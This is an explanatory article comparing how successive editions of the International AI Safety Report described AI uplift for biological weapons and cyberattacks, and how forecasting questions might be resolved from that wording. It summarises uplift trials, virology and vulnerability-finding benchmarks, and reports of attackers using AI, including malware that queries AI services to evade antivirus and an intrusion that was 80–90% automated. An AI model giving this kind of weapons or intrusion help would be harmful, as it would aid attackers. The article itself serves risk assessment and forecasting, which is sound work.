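# Biological and Cyber Uplift in the International AI Safety Report, 2025 to 2026: What Changed, and Which Statement Should Settle a Forecast

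## What is the International AI Safety Report, and why would a forecast depend on its wording?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on what AI can do, what dangers follow and how to manage them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international bodies advise him on the text. The review covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models and systems behind chatbots. Among the dangers it assesses are AI help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. People who forecast how those dangers will develop need an authority that can later settle who was right, and a review involving this many governments is an obvious candidate.

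The idea dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support the project. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The statement limited the report to summarising existing research and ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations.

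In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) then set out working principles. These kept both limits and gave the Chair the final say on wording. They also required the writers to state where experts agree and to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. This matters a good deal to forecasters, because writers who follow that rule will often produce a paragraph with evidence on both sides and no verdict.

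### The documents and their dates

The Interim Report came out on 17 May 2024 as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, according to the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That autumn, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that AI changes too quickly for a single yearly publication, and began a series of short reports on selected subjects to appear between editions. Press releases give the dates of both Key Updates (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025) and of the second full edition (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

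| Document | Published | Contents and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | 17 May 2024 | Preliminary review for the Seoul summit |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | Full review for the Paris summit; writing ended on 5 December 2024 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New AI capabilities and what they mean for risks, biological and cyber risks included |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
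| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Full review for the India summit; evidence published before December 2025 |

Each edition rests on older evidence than its cover date suggests. Bengio (2025) says in *International AI Safety Report* that writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. Between those dates, OpenAI shared early test results in which its o3 model beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio added a signed Chair's note about them. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025, about nine weeks before release. The 2026 edition therefore does not cover studies or attacks from January 2026. By December 2026, even its newest evidence is a year old, in a field where Bengio says significant changes happen over months and sometimes weeks.

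The second edition appears to be the latest document in the series as of December 2026. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a web page revised on 1 June 2026, mentions only two Key Updates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites the February edition. This evidence is indirect, so a resolver should check the report's own website, where the UK government has said that updates and future reports will appear.

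On 1 July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel released a preliminary report on AI that is easy to mistake for a new edition of the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio as one of the panel's co-chairs, so a question that refers only to "Bengio's AI report" could now mean either document. The panel is a separate body and covers a wider subject, including human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed their second edition partly to complement the panel's work, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but keeping weapons and cyberattacks.

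### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the baseline. In a hypothetical study, 200 novices with little training in biology attempt the same laboratory procedure. Of the 100 who may use only the internet, 10 succeed. Of the 100 who may also use a chatbot, 15 succeed. The uplift is 5 percentage points, which can also be correctly described as a 50% increase in successes, though that sounds more alarming.

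The uplift figure depends on the baseline group, so it can change even if the chatbot doesn't. If the baseline group had a good textbook and 13 of them succeeded, the uplift would drop to 2 points. The figure also varies by chance. With a hundred people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 5-point difference runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. The researchers would report no statistically significant effect, but they couldn't exclude a large one. With a thousand people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 2 and 8 points. A small study can therefore lead researchers to say they "cannot rule out" a danger, which is different from finding that the danger exists.

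People easily confuse three claims: that a model has relevant knowledge, that a person does better with the model, and that real-world attacks increase. Knowledge is the easiest to test because it doesn't require novice participants. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result measures the model's knowledge, but uplift also depends on whether a novice would think to ask the right question, understand the answer and have the manual skill to act on it. In the first edition, Bengio warned that a novice with a well-formulated plan might still be unable to carry it out.

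For attacks to increase, somebody must also want to attack, choose this method over simpler ones and get hold of the materials. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations, but this does not show that AI made them more effective. Bengio and colleagues caution that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend in attacks to AI with confidence, because unrelated factors may explain it.

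### How a forecasting question ends, and why experts settle it

A forecasting question asks for the probability that a statement will turn out true by a given date. Its author also writes resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the question ends as Yes or No, and usually names a source to consult. When the date arrives, a resolver reads the source, applies the criteria and announces the result, which determines scores and winnings. Depending on the platform, the resolver may be the question's author, a staff member or a group of voters. If the question is whether a named weather station will record more than 10 millimetres of rain on 1 March, the resolver reads a number from a table, so there is little to dispute.

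No instrument does the same for uplift, and biological attacks are too rare for us to measure it by counting them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four groups attempt an attack in a decade, and that AI raises each group's chance of success from 10% to 15%. The probability that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, without AI and 0.85⁴, or about 52%, with it. A decade without a successful attack is the most likely outcome in either case, so it would be very weak evidence about whether AI helps.

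Experiments could in principle provide better evidence, but law and caution restrict them. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI help with actual weapons, or publish what they find, may unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and someone must then judge how far the results apply to weapons. The earlier uplift studies also had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and they quickly went out of date as models improved.

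Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Bengio writes in the first edition that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical bottlenecks they face, and AI safety assessments is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Governments also often classify data on how states use AI. Outsiders therefore cannot use this evidence to resolve a forecasting question.

So a question writer looks for experts who will weigh the incomplete public evidence and write down a judgement. An AI company can assess its own model sooner, but it has a commercial interest in the result. A single experiment gives an exact number, but only for one set of models, one task and one group of participants. The International AI Safety Report draws on many studies, and the UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first edition. This breadth and independence give the report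 its authority and are good reasons to prefer it, but its evidence base is published research, not classified material. The report is also written for policymakers, who can use a carefully qualified paragraph, while a resolver has to turn that paragraph into a one-word answer.

### One question, two defensible answers

In March 2025, soon after the first edition, someone could have posted the question "Will the next International AI Safety Report find that AI gives novices meaningful uplift in making biological weapons?" It names a respected source and sounds precise enough. In February 2026, the resolver would turn to the second edition's section on biological and chemical risks.

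A reader can defend Yes by citing a passage on what has changed since January 2025, where Bengio and colleagues write that studies and benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". That is nearly the definition of uplift, and "substantially" is at least as strong as "meaningful". The question also asks about novices, and elsewhere in the section they say that AI lets novices find and contextualise relevant information faster than they could with internet searches.

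A reader who prefers No can point to the rest of the sentence, "but larger studies are needed to confirm these results", and to the verb "suggest", which is weaker than "find". A heading in the same section calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", and the experiment with the most striking result measured proxy tasks, not the making of a weapon. Where the report connects novices directly with creating biological weapons, it says that developers could not exclude meaningful assistance, which is a "cannot rule out" statement and not a finding of uplift. The word "next" is also open to dispute, since the First Key Update of October 2025 has "International AI Safety Report" in its title too.

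Neither reader has misread the text, but the difference between their readings matters a lot to a forecaster. Suppose it is March 2025 and she expects a 5% chance of a plain Yes in the report, a 10% chance of a plain No, and an 85% chance of a hedged passage like the one that appeared. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the resolver will read a hedged passage as Yes, her forecast should be 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 22%. If she puts that chance at 80%, her forecast should be 73%, even though her opinion of what AI can do for a novice is the same.

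## What did the reports say about AI help with biological and chemical weapons?

Four documents in the series assess AI help with biological weapons: the Interim Report, the two full editions and the First Key Update. None of them finds that AI enables a novice to make such a weapon. The wording grew more serious between May 2024 and February 2026, though not with every new document. The table compares the main phrases, starting with those from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

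| Document | On the help AI gives | On the strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | AI systems "do not present a clear current threat" | Studies "do not provide clear evidence" of uplift over the internet |
| Bengio, first edition, January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" |
| Bengio and colleagues, First Key Update, October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | "limited and contested" |
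| Bengio and colleagues, second edition, February 2026 | Developers were "unable to exclude the possibility" of meaningful help to novices | "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed" |

The October 2025 phrase is more tentative than the January one, but it seems to describe more help. According to the January report, AI was already lowering some barriers, which may mean modest help with a single step. The October Key Update said AI "could soon" assist someone to develop a weapon, which suggests help with much more of the work. Models had improved in those nine months, and developers had added safeguards. The Key Update is also inconsistent, because Bengio and colleagues write in its summary box that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", in the present tense and without a hedge.

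The word "mixed" is also a poor guide to what changed. The Interim Report already stated that "current evidence is mixed" 21 months before the second edition used the word in a heading. In 2024 the word referred to a few studies of whether AI helps people find information. By 2026 it referred to a trial that found substantial help and earlier studies that found little or none. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the next edition would still call the evidence mixed would have learned very little about the risk.

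### What researchers had tested by May 2024

The Interim Report had few experiments to draw on. These tested whether AI gives people better access to information than the internet does, but none tested whether it helps them with practical laboratory work. The report did not assess chemical weapons, citing insufficient scientific work. In a footnote, it also questions whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk, and adds that it is hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

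In January 2025, Bengio said the earlier experiments had found "no significant improvement" over the internet. That phrase describes only the results of tests, so it is slightly firmer than the 2024 wording, "do not provide clear evidence", which also allows for tests that nobody had run. Bengio and colleagues later identified two of the earlier uplift studies, one from the research organisation RAND and one from OpenAI.

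### What OpenAI's o1 results measured

The January 2025 wording is based largely on one model, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. According to Bengio, evaluators rated its plans for producing biological weapons above plans written by experts with a PhD 72% of the time. The plans also included details the expert evaluators could not find online. Evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy in spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73% with o1. On one set of weapons-related questions, accuracy rose from 15% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 80% for o1.

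These gains are large, but none of them measures uplift, because the evaluators compared documents rather than people working with and without AI. GPT-4's laboratory instructions were already slightly better than those of PhD-level experts, yet experiments with a range of earlier models had found that people using AI wrote no significantly better weapons plans than people using only the internet. A model can write a good plan without making its user noticeably better at planning, let alone at carrying out the plan.

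OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully assist experts in planning how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Bengio notes that OpenAI did not test whether o1 was useful to novices, and that nobody had yet published an evaluation of how well novices perform laboratory work under AI instruction. He also warns that o1's instructions often left out crucial safety information, which could cause serious accidents. The statement that "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" therefore reflects a lack of testing rather than ambiguous test results.

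The first edition of the International AI Safety Report cites tests in which AI helped novices develop plans faster than they could with the internet alone. A resolver who counts speed as uplift could therefore have answered Yes based on that edition, a year before the passages that now seem to support that answer.

### Chemical weapons and specialised tools

The editions discuss biological and chemical weapons together, but the evidence on chemical weapons is weaker. The first edition's phrase about lower barriers covers both kinds of weapon, but the o1 results it relies on concern biology. The corresponding passage of the First Key Update covers only biological risk, and the second edition acknowledges that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention. The virology results are therefore not a good reason for confidence in a forecast about chemical weapons.

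The evidence also covers models other than chatbots. Both editions count some models trained on scientific data as general-purpose AI, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used a biological model to generate from scratch a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not humans. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any form of safeguard. Developers are adding chat interfaces to such tools, which makes them easier to operate, but there is little research on how this affects novices. For now, these results mainly concern what experts could do, and a question about "AI help with biological weapons" would include them unless its author excluded them.

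### What the second edition added

The evidence about what models know became considerably stronger between the two editions. In the best-known result, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions draw on knowledge that virologists consider rare. The test was developed with industry support, according to *Latest from the FMF* by the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. Bengio and colleagues add that leading models now approach or exceed expert performance on a range of tests resembling weapons-related tasks. The evidence in the first edition was much narrower and relied heavily on o1.

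Unlike the first edition, the second includes a trial in which people with AI did clearly better than people with only the internet. Anthropic published the trial alongside its model Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, and those with AI could use systems without the relevant safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that the AI systems provided "substantial assistance".

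The edition describes the trial in one sentence and gives no number of participants, scores or margin of error, so a reader cannot tell how substantial the assistance was or how precisely Anthropic measured it. The trial deserves weight because it compared people with people, which the o1 and o3 tests did not. But Anthropic sells the model, and it did not treat the trial as decisive. After all its testing of Claude Opus 4, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the capability thresholds in its safety policy.

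*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary published on the same day as the second edition, describes the change over the year as a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. That is a fair description of the change in knowledge and troubleshooting, and in the conduct of the companies, several of which released models with extra filters on what users could ask and what the models could answer. It remained unclear whether a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as significant barriers for novices, and that researchers disagree about whether AI mainly enables novices or makes people with expertise more efficient.

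### Why "cannot rule out" is not a finding of uplift

The phrase "rule out" appeared in the series earlier than the 2026 headlines suggest. The Interim Report described future threats as hard to rule out. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that rapid advances made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". By the First Key Update, developers were saying something similar about models they had already released. This shift from future models to released ones is probably the most important change in the biological wording.

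The companies' statements differed, however. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as having "High" capability as a precaution, but said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would show that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its thresholds. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk, a sign that a model may be nearing a critical level. Bengio and colleagues write that multiple developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a reasonable summary for a policymaker but leaves out these differences.

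OpenAI's ratings rose from "low" to "medium" to "High", but the last two rested on different kinds of findings. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" because it concluded that the model could meaningfully help experts. It rated the 2025 models "High" because it could not rule out that they would help novices. The "High" rating is more alarming because it concerns a much larger group of people, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI had not established that the models would help them.

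An invented example shows how much the two kinds of statement can differ. Suppose a company decides that a model needs special safeguards if it doubles novices' success rate at a test task. It recruits 40 people. Five of the 20 with only the internet succeed, compared with 7 of the 20 with AI. The success rate is 1.4 times as high with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.7, so the company has neither demonstrated uplift nor ruled out a doubling. It then repeats the trial with 2,000 people and gets the same success rates. The interval now runs from about 1.2 to 1.6, so the company has demonstrated uplift and ruled out a doubling.

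In this example, only the trial that finds uplift rules out the danger. Whether a trial can do so depends on the company's threshold as well as the trial's size. A company that ran no tests could truthfully say that it could not rule out a doubling.

Such a statement is still some evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that a model gives novices meaningful uplift at 30%. She thinks its developer would fail to rule this out 95% of the time if the uplift were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because the tests are weak. The statement should then raise her probability to about 40%. If the tests were so good that the developer would fail only 10% of the time when there was no real uplift, it should raise her probability to about 80%. She can rarely tell from the published wording how good the tests were. She should also be careful about counting each company's statement as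 separate evidence, since the companies probably rely on similar tests of similar models.

### The trial that came two weeks too late

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues mention a forthcoming uplift study on novices, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), published on 18 February 2026, 15 days after the edition, very probably reports that study. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The match is an inference because the edition does not name the study, but the subject and timing fit, and the Forum funded the published trial with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. It would be surprising if the Forum had funded two such trials at once.

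The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups had the internet, but one group of 76 had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no protocols or technical instruction. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

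The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The available models included o3 and the Claude Opus 4 series, which also produced the second edition's most striking results. One such result was outperforming 94% of virologists on a written test, but access to AI did not measurably help novices complete the laboratory work.

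Almost nobody had expected this result. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both groups, but the group with AI by far more. Active Site, which ran the trial, confirms in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts were surprised. These errors are a reason for caution when forecasting novice uplift from benchmark scores.

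So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference, which means the result does not show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer whose threshold is a doubling could therefore truthfully say that it could not rule one out, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

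The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells growing over several rounds, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That second result deserves some caution because it leaves out everyone who dropped out, and because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

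Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it gives an approximate upper limit, which the developers' statements lack. For these models, tasks and participants, an average effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

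Hong and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge produced so little success partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, which doesn't reflect the questions a novice knows how to ask. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and more skilful users might have got more out of the same systems.

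### Does the trial overturn the 2026 wording?

Bengio and colleagues had written that larger studies were needed to confirm that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet does. This larger study did not confirm that for laboratory work. If the results had appeared before the evidence cut-off, they would have had good reason to state that the largest trial on novices had found no significant effect. They could still have called the evidence mixed.

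The Cambridge trial does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two measured different things. Anthropic used stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on laboratory skills and provided the materials and equipment. AI could help a novice substantially with the acquisition tasks and only slightly with the laboratory work. Participants in the Cambridge trial also did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project, which would have been harder for both groups. A novice attempting an actual attack would need to succeed at every stage, so substantial help with one stage may make little difference if nearly everyone still fails at another.

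A more serious limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025, which are well over a year old as of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models, interfaces and users' skills are all changing. Active Site calls the result a "snapshot" and a baseline for future comparisons. It is good evidence that the benchmark scores of 2025 overstated what novices could do that year, but weaker evidence about what they can do with current models.

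A newer study of novices points the other way, but it took place entirely on computers. Scale Labs, which ran it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search on complex biosecurity tasks, and exceeded trained experts on several benchmarks. This is real uplift, but the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study.

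If someone asked in early 2026 whether a study would show that AI gives novices significant uplift in biology, the answer could thus have been Yes based on the computer-based study or No based on the main result of the laboratory trial. Each answer would have been correct for the task the researchers set.

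## What did the reports say about AI help with cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks provide a kind of evidence that biological weapons do not, because attackers already use AI and AI companies sometimes catch them doing it. In January 2025, the first edition described "growing but currently limited risks". In February 2026, the second edition reported "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. These phrases alone don't show how the risk changed, because the first describes its size and the second is about whether attackers use AI at all. The second edition gives no overall verdict to replace "limited".

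The table compares what both editions and the First Key Update said on four separate questions: what AI can do, whether attackers use it, how much of an attack it can carry out alone, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

| Claim | First edition, January 2025 | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks" | AI can "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions" | "particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code" |
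| Use by attackers | State-sponsored attackers are "actively exploring AI" | State-linked and criminal groups are "actively using AI models" | "strong evidence" that criminal and state-sponsored attackers "actively use AI" |
| Autonomy | AI had "not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions" | "significant weaknesses" in carrying out full attacks without human guidance | AI "cannot yet execute them autonomously" |
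| Balance between attackers and defenders | "remains unclear" | "currently unclear" | "remains uncertain" |

The wording on attackers' use of AI changed the most, and most of that change had appeared by October 2025. The wording on the balance between attack and defense hardly changed. The documents give the most numbers on AI capability, and those numbers require the most care to interpret.

### Why 79% and 77% are not comparable

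The first edition reports that OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities (software weaknesses an attacker could exploit) in a test, compared with 21% for the older GPT-4o. Both later documents report that an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The 79% and 77% figures measure very different things, so they don't show that AI got slightly worse in a year.

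The 79% comes from a benchmark built on material from an earlier round of the same contest. In *HonestCyberEval*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2024) used a copy of the web server Nginx in which DARPA's organisers had planted 14 flaws. For each flaw, they gave each model the file containing it, the code of the test program and the type of error to trigger. They repaired the other 13 flaws so they would not distract the model. The model then had up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggered the error, with feedback on its failures.

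With only 14 flaws, each one changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points. The published percentages fit 11 successes for o1 and 3 for GPT-4o. If we treat the flaws as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 52% to 92% for o1 and 8% to 48% for GPT-4o. In a later version of the paper, Ristea and Mavroudis report 13 successes for o1-preview, an early version of o1, 9 for the full o1, and 5 for GPT-4o. The improvement over GPT-4o is convincing, but the exact percentage is not very stable.

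The DARPA final of August 2025 was a much larger exercise, in which seven teams entered complete systems that combined language models with conventional security tools, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, whereas running o1-preview on the whole Nginx benchmark cost about $106. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects taken from 24 real software repositories. In 16 projects a planted flaw could be anywhere in the code, while in the other 32 the systems had to examine a recent change, which narrowed the search considerably.

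Conventional tools account for a good part of the result. Zhang and colleagues later tested fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. On its own, without any language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the language models, which could work out complicated input formats and reason about a change in the code. This is good evidence that AI helps to find vulnerabilities.

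The 77% is the combined score of all the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but Bengio credited it to "one AI system" in the First Key Update, and the second edition repeats the attribution. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the finalists together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and patched 43, or 61%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction that reduces the total from 70 to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. The winning system cannot have found all 54 flaws by itself, because it failed on every challenge from one Java project in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, other systems found flaws.

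The 79% is one model's score when it was shown where to look, and the 77% is an outdated figure for what seven systems found between them. Both tests only required producing an input that made a program misbehave. An attacker would usually have to do a lot more work to turn that into control of someone's computer.

These details could decide a forecasting question. Suppose the question was whether the second edition would report an AI system that found at least 80% of the vulnerabilities in a test. A resolver who relied on the printed 77% would answer No. Someone who checked DARPA's corrected figure might answer Yes, then have to change it to No after learning that seven systems had produced that figure.

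### Two competitions in one sentence

The second edition's Key information box, the bulleted summary that opens the section, contains another error. According to the box, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a "premier cyber competition", which placed it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. This result could not have come from the DARPA contest, because that contest had 42 teams in its semifinal and seven in its final, and all of the finalists were automated systems.

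The top 5% figure almost certainly comes from a different event, called AI vs. Humans. The box has no citation, so the match is based on the numbers, which fit closely. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes this event, a 48-hour contest in March 2025 for which 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human. The best AI agent solved 19 of the 20 challenges and came 20th, just inside the top 5%. A footnote in the paper mentions the DARPA contest as a separate competition with a different focus.

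The events also tested different skills. AI vs. Humans was a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams solve security puzzles to uncover hidden text. Its puzzles involved cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. The organisers set the difficulty so that their own earlier agent would solve about half the puzzles. Of the 403 registered teams, 245 solved nothing. The best agent finished in the top 13% of the other 158.

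Both results are real, and either would support the statement that AI scores well in cyber competitions. The sentence in the box joins them, which suggests that an AI agent outperformed nearly 400 mostly human teams at finding flaws in real software, but neither contest tested that. The section's main text gives the 77% without the top 5%. A resolver should not rely on the sentence in the box for a question about AI and human experts.

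### How far capability really moved

The first edition stated that AI models "still cannot beat human experts" at cyberattacks and struggled with more complex scenarios. Two months later, most of the agents in the AI vs. Humans contest beat most of the human teams. Agents did less well in harder contests. Petrov and Volkov report that, a week after that event, the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges in a larger competition and came 859th among 8,129 registered teams. About two-thirds of those challenges required interaction with an external machine, as a real attack would. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that reached the top 3% in a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one.

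Some of the improvement came from better use of existing models. On one popular benchmark, researchers first reported that GPT-4o solved up to 40% of the tasks. Petrov and Volkov report that another group reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the software around it. A low score in one edition may therefore reflect how little effort the testers made, and a higher score in the next need not mean a better model.

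Still, the change in wording was justified. The evidence available in January 2025 already included a case in which AI helped find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. By February 2026 it also included the DARPA final, in which the systems found 25 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, according to Zhang and colleagues. Finding vulnerabilities is the best-supported part of the capability claim.

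### What the "strong evidence" of use is evidence for

The first edition's main text was less tentative about attackers' use of AI than its summary. It noted that state-sponsored groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, analyse published vulnerabilities, help with scripts and avoid detection. The First Key Update listed almost the same activities, so the table exaggerates the change by making it look as though attackers went from exploring AI to using it within a year. The update also added criminal groups and a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that malicious language models were lowering entry barriers for offenders.

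So there was new evidence, but part of the apparent change came from the January summary's wording. More evidence then appeared before the second edition. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools, and experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running to generate code that evades antivirus programs. They also note that AI companies now frequently report attempts to misuse their systems. "Strong evidence" of use seems a fair description of this.

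Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. A company can see what its customers ask for, so it is well placed to report that an attacker used its model, but it usually cannot tell whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. It also can't see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Attackers therefore probably use AI more widely than is reported, and how much it helps them remains largely unmeasured.

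Neither edition's cyber section cites an uplift study of attackers. This is the reverse of the biological evidence, which includes experiments with novices but no record of attackers succeeding with AI's help. Bengio and colleagues come closest to an uplift finding in one entry of a table of threats in the second edition. They judge that some people who steal data or credentials would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, but that AI's contribution to the overall increase in such attacks has been limited and is probably secondary to other factors.

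An increase in recorded attacks is weak evidence on this point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 2,000 attacks a year and defenders detect half of them, so they record 1,000. If better tools let them detect 65%, they will record 1,300, a 30% rise with no change in the number of attacks. Bengio and colleagues give improved detection as one possible explanation for the observed trends.

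The series became more cautious about cause and effect between October and February. In the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that the time available to fix a published vulnerability had shrunk to days in some cases as a result of AI's new abilities. The second edition says AI appears to have contributed to this trend but is "likely secondary to other factors".

The second edition is inconsistent about the overall effect, though. Its Key information box says it is uncertain whether AI has increased the scale and severity of cyberattacks. Its main text says AI is "contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale", and that only its exact effect on frequency is unknown. Both statements could be true if the box refers to all cyberattacks together and the main text to how individual attacks work, but the report does not draw that distinction. A question about whether AI has increased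 the scale of attacks could therefore resolve either way, depending on which passage the resolver reads.

### What an 80–90% automated intrusion means

In a cyberattack, the attacker studies the target, finds a way in, gains wider access and then carries out their goal, such as stealing data. The first edition noted that published AI systems had not carried out real intrusions on their own, partly because one wrong character can make a whole step fail. In October 2025, Bengio still considered people working with AI the main near-term threat.

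In November 2025, a few weeks before the second edition's evidence cut-off, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how the developer measured effort.

If human labour were the only limit on attackers, automating 80–90% of it would let the same people carry out five to ten times as many intrusions. That is an upper limit, because the decisions left to people may be the hardest part, and people also have to deal with the AI's mistakes. The figure also doesn't mean that AI was 80–90% of the way to attacking alone, because an attack would still fail without a person if the remaining decisions are essential and the AI cannot make them.

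The Key information box states both that AI "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously and that nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack. The second claim is rather weak support for the first, because attackers seldom publish their methods and victims may not be able to tell whether a person or a program was responsible. Laboratory studies provide better support. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems in these studies ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

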